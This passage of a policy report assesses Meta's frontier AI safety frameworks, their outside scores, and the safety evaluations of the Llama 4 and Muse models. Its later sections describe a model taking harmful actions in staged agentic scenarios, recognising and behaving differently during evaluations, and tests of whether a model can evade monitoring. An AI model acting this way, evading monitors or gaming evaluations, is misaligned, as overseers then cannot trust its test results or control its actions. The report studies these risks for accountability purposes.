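| II. Set thresholds, explain them and give examples | Three thresholds and six outcomes, with reasons, but no clear way for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed a threshold | Partly met |
| III. Explain mitigations, including security | General examples such as further training, misuse filters, blocking by location and staged release; few security details | Partly met |
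| IV. Say what happens at a threshold, and stop if necessary | Explicit promises not to release and to stop development, with the exceptions discussed above | Mostly met |
| V. Keep improving these methods | Plans for research on evaluations, mitigations and monitoring of open models after release, but no timetable | Mostly met |
| VI. Assign responsibility and resources | A review process with an unnamed leadership team; no information on resources | Partly met |
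| VII. Report publicly on implementation, and share sensitive details with trusted bodies | Plans for model cards and research papers, but no promise to publish threshold decisions or share withheld details with governments | Partly met |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders help assess the risks, the framework and compliance | A role for outside experts in assessing risks, but nothing on who checks that Meta follows the framework | Mostly missing |

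Some of these results are debatable. For example, Meta withheld the full steps of its threat scenarios because it was still working out how to balance transparency and security. Under the Seoul text, companies may withhold information that would increase risk, and a detailed plan for a biological attack clearly would. But the eighth commitment is to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so Meta could have met it just by saying that nobody outside the company checked its compliance.

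Outside groups disagreed about whether Meta had kept its Seoul pledge. The Center for AI Policy commended it for fulfilling its commitments and welcomed its admission that some models might be too dangerous to release. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, listed Meta among the ten of sixteen signatories that had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Meta met the deadline, unlike Mistral. But under the Seoul text, companies were to publish a framework to show how they had achieved the other commitments, and by that stricter standard The Midas Project was right. It also found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at all the companies with policies, including OpenAI and Microsoft as well as Meta.

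## How the framework was scored, applied and replaced

SaferAI gave Meta's new framework 22% in July 2025, just above Google DeepMind's 20%. Stelling and colleagues posted SaferAI's full study that December and later revised it. They scored Meta at 21%, fourth of twelve companies, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and the technology company G42 (24%), whose framework SaferAI had helped to write.

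### What the later scores measured

Stelling and colleagues checked each framework against 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Meta's total of 21.25 is the average of its scores in those dimensions (23, 27, 20 and 15).

| Dimension | Meta | Median | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
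| Risk treatment | 20% | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |
| Overall | 21% | 18% | Anthropic, 34% |

Meta scored best on describing the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. It got 41% for risk modelling, more than any other company, largely because it had published threat scenarios for each outcome. The outcomes themselves earned it 75% for qualitative risk tolerance. Meta also had the highest score for risk tolerance as a whole, which SaferAI had considered most important in 2024, but that score was only 22%. No company stated both the probability and the severity of harm it would accept. Meta got 10% on that criterion because it said it hoped the science of quantifying risk would improve.

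The framework lost points for saying little about how its protections would work. On security, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for stating how tightly it would restrict access at each risk level, but 10% for describing the measures that would achieve this. They also gave its standard for misuse safeguards 10%, because Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate" levels without defining them.

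Meta scored worse on governance. It got 75% for explaining how it decides whether to release a model, but only 10% for external audit and nothing for internal audit or for an executive in charge of risk. SaferAI gave it 25% for a risk committee, counting its unnamed leadership team as a partial substitute.

All of these scores rate what companies promised. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company had made a commitment, but did not judge whether it would work or whether the company had kept it. They acknowledged that this could overrate a company that made many promises but did little. They gave Meta's promise to stop development 50%, the joint highest score, even though they criticised the "uniquely enable" test it depended on.

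On the 2024 scale, 21% would be 1.05 out of 5, just inside what seems to have been the "weak" band. The later study's scale is a better guide to what 21% means. A company gets 25% on a criterion it has "partially addressed with limited information" and 10% on one it has barely acknowledged.

Meta scored about eight percentage points higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the two scores measure different things. In 2024 SaferAI read everything a company had published. The later rounds covered only frameworks, because a research paper may describe a practice the company has since dropped, and because large companies publish more papers. Meta's tests of Llama 3, which probably earned it most of its points in 2024, counted for nothing in 2025. SaferAI also added governance, Meta's worst dimension. Without it, Meta's average would have been about 23%.

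Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5 in 2024, equivalent to 44%, which is ten points more than it got in the later study. The stricter method probably explains much of the drop, though some of Anthropic's commitments may also have weakened. Meta had a written policy in 2025, a clear improvement on 2024, when it had none. But because the method changed, it is impossible to tell from these scores how much Meta's risk management improved.

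Assessments that also consider companies' conduct have been harsher on Meta. AI Lab Watch, which counts safety research and model cards as well as frameworks, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% as SaferAI but gave Meta only 5%. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta an F in December 2024, a D in both of its 2025 editions and a D+ in July 2026. Stelling and colleagues attributed Meta's narrow lead over Google DeepMind to its more explicit threat scenarios and monitoring plans, and to Google DeepMind's heavier use of phrases such as "if deemed necessary". That explanation is believable because Meta's document was more explicit, even though the broader assessments suggest that Google DeepMind had better practices.

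### Llama 4

Meta's first major test under the framework was the release of its open-weight Llama 4 models in April 2025, two months after the framework was published. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in a catalogue of technology companies' policies, quotes the relevant part of the model card. In it, Meta described recurring red-teaming, early work with subject-matter experts, and extra attention to three "critical risk areas": weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), child safety, and help with cyberattacks. Meta also concluded that the models would not plausibly enable a catastrophe through cyberattacks.

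Meta gave less evidence for Llama 4 than for Llama 3.1, when it had described the design of its biological study and published figures from its hacking experiment. It said what it had tested Llama 4 for but gave readers little evidence with which to check its conclusions. This mattered more because the release was irreversible.

Meta didn't necessarily break its framework. It had never promised to publish its threshold decisions, and the framework covered only models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Meta could have argued that Llama 4 was not advanced enough to be covered. A company slightly behind its rivals could have released model after model without ever having to apply the policy.

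### The 2026 framework

Meta replaced its 2025 policy with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026, the day before it released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models. Meta was still using version 2 when it assessed a new model in July.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those more capable than the most advanced existing models | Those likely to surpass Meta's own or the most advanced models in a risk area, or to match one Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards; also any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
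| High threshold | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
| Critical threshold | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or the 2025 test applies: develop with mitigations |
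| Risks covered | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Who decides | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |

The new main test is much easier for a dangerous model to meet. A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in that outcome, so a model can qualify even if another company's would do just as well. "Uniquely enable" remains only as one of two ways to reach the critical threshold.

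Meta also changed its baseline for comparison. An outcome now counts as new if people could not achieve it with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". For the cyber scenarios, Meta likewise compares an attack's cost and speed with what would be feasible without frontier AI. This largely fixes the problem of a moving baseline, under which each company's release could make the next look harmless. However, Meta still defines an uplift study as one in which the control group has "existing AI models", and it does not specify which comparison would prevail.

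The framework now includes numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and measures "pass@10", the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the result reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high risk and withholds that deployment until it has run harder tests. A model can reach this threshold while failing most of its attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a challenge only 13% of the time has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

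The example Meta gives for biological safeguards is far less demanding. On BioTIER, a test that includes information that could help someone develop biological weapons, a system must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use typical methods to get around safeguards. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them. Even weak figures are progress, because Stelling and colleagues had found no company that set measurable standards of this kind.

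Loss of control was the largest gap in the 2025 framework. In the new one, Meta looks for failures in two controls, the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it afterwards. It does not try to list the disasters that might follow if people could no longer stop an AI system. One early test checks whether a model can pursue a side task that competes with its main task while still doing the main one well. If it can, Meta checks whether it can also identify and evade a monitoring system. This approach is sensible because an unprecedented catastrophe is difficult to simulate. Meta leaves two other failures, the gradual erosion of human oversight and a model's escape from containment, for further research.

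Naming the decision-makers fixes another obvious omission, but their independence is doubtful. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, who oversees the evaluations and approves deployment. Meta also mentions a company-wide launch review and oversight by the board, but doesn't say whether either can overrule the Chief AI Officer. Meta plans to let staff report violations anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. However, every report would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director, the two people most likely to be responsible for a violation. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, allows complaints about its equivalent officer to go to board members.

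### Was anything loosened?

The rule at the high threshold changed mostly in wording. In 2025 Meta would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and in 2026 it will deploy one only after the same reduction.

The change at the critical threshold matters more. In the earlier text, Meta wrote that if it could not mitigate a critical risk, "we will stop development". In the new one, Meta says it will continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase it does not define there. Elsewhere it requires safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which is a firmer condition, and Meta must still stop if it cannot meet it. But although Meta is now stricter about which models are dangerous, it has replaced its explicit commitment to stop with a vaguer one to decide whether to continue.

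SaferAI gave its 21% score to the 2025 text, so the score should not be applied to the new framework. Under the same criteria, the new framework would probably gain points for its measurable safeguards and for governance, since Anthropic earned 75% for having a named risk officer. It might lose some for its weaker promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute gave its D+ three months after the replacement, but that grade covers much more than the framework.

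The wording now also has legal consequences. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that covers even models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though what would count as a violation is unclear. A flat promise to stop is easier to enforce than a promise to keep risks acceptable, so Meta's lawyers may prefer the new version. The law probably also encouraged some of the improvements, since Meta's figure of 10²⁶ operations matches the law's definition of a frontier model and Meta now promises to assess the risks of internal use.

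The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. It is still bound by the Act but must show that it complies in another way.

### Meta's 2026 models

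Under the new framework, Meta must publish a "preparedness report" on each frontier release, open or closed, "in a timely manner". The report should give the test results, the risk ratings before and after safeguards, and the reasons for releasing the model. Meta may redact trade secrets.

Meta has done this for its Muse Spark models. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) summarised the findings on 8 April, the day the first model was released. The full account, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April, almost three weeks later. Meta published a separate report on a variant called Muse Spark Contemplating. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) came out on 9 July, the same day as the model.

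These reports contain far more than the Llama 4 model card. Meta judged that Muse Spark probably reached the high threshold for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. It then added refusal training, systems to detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users, and rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". The deployed system refused 98% of the BioTIER requests, compared with 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

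Those safeguards depend on Meta keeping control of the model. At first, people could use Muse Spark only through Meta's own products, and Meta did not test what would happen if someone retrained it for harmful purposes, because no user had the weights. Skipping that test was reasonable for a closed release, but the same evidence would not justify releasing the weights.

With Muse Spark 1.1, Meta also let outside developers connect the model to their own software. The model's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 65% to 93%, and Meta could no longer rule out high cyber risk before safeguards were applied. This was a fairly cautious judgement, since the model succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at a harder set of simulated attacks. The framework seems to have worked as intended here, because a more capable model, offered to users in a riskier way, received a higher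 risk rating and additional protections.

The loss-of-control results are less comforting. One test, Agentic Misalignment, measures how often a model takes harmful actions as an agent in staged scenarios. In its framework, Meta gives 50% as an example of the highest rate it would accept from models with certain capabilities. Muse Spark, released the day after the framework, scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. The limit is very generous, and outsiders cannot tell whether Meta chose it with that result in mind. Meta pointed out that its assistant did not yet work as an agent in this way. By July, when the new model did, the score had fallen to 1.1%.

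It was also uncertain whether the tests reflected Muse Spark's normal behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, found that it recognised when it was being evaluated more often than any other model the group had seen. In a follow-up, Meta found that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. Meta conceded that a sufficiently strategic model could make its results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out. Meta deserves credit for admitting this, which is the kind of detail the Llama 4 card lacked.

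Meta's record on later releases is thinner. Muse Glimmer is an open-weight model of about 30 billion parameters that Meta trained to imitate Muse Spark. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates it "moderate or lower" for all three kinds of risk, but marks the cyber and loss-of-control ratings as "inferred". Meta presumably made the plausible assumption that a small copy would be no more dangerous than the original, which it had rated moderate in both areas. But before an open release of a frontier model, Meta's framework calls for training the model on dangerous tasks to find the upper limit of its abilities, and an inferred rating is no substitute for that. Glimmer may be too weak to count as a frontier model, in which case the requirement would not apply.

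On 12 October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it considers competitive with the best models. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Meta would publish a model card with some safety details that day and a fuller report later. Meta claimed to have strengthened its safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. As with the first Muse Spark, Meta released the model before publishing the full evidence, which the phrase "in a timely manner" is loose enough to permit.

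Meta had not announced whether it would publish Wonder's weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, noted that the choice would affect how Meta files in Europe. If Meta moved the model from closed to open release, its own framework would also require it to update its preparedness report and test its safeguards against people who can retrain the model.
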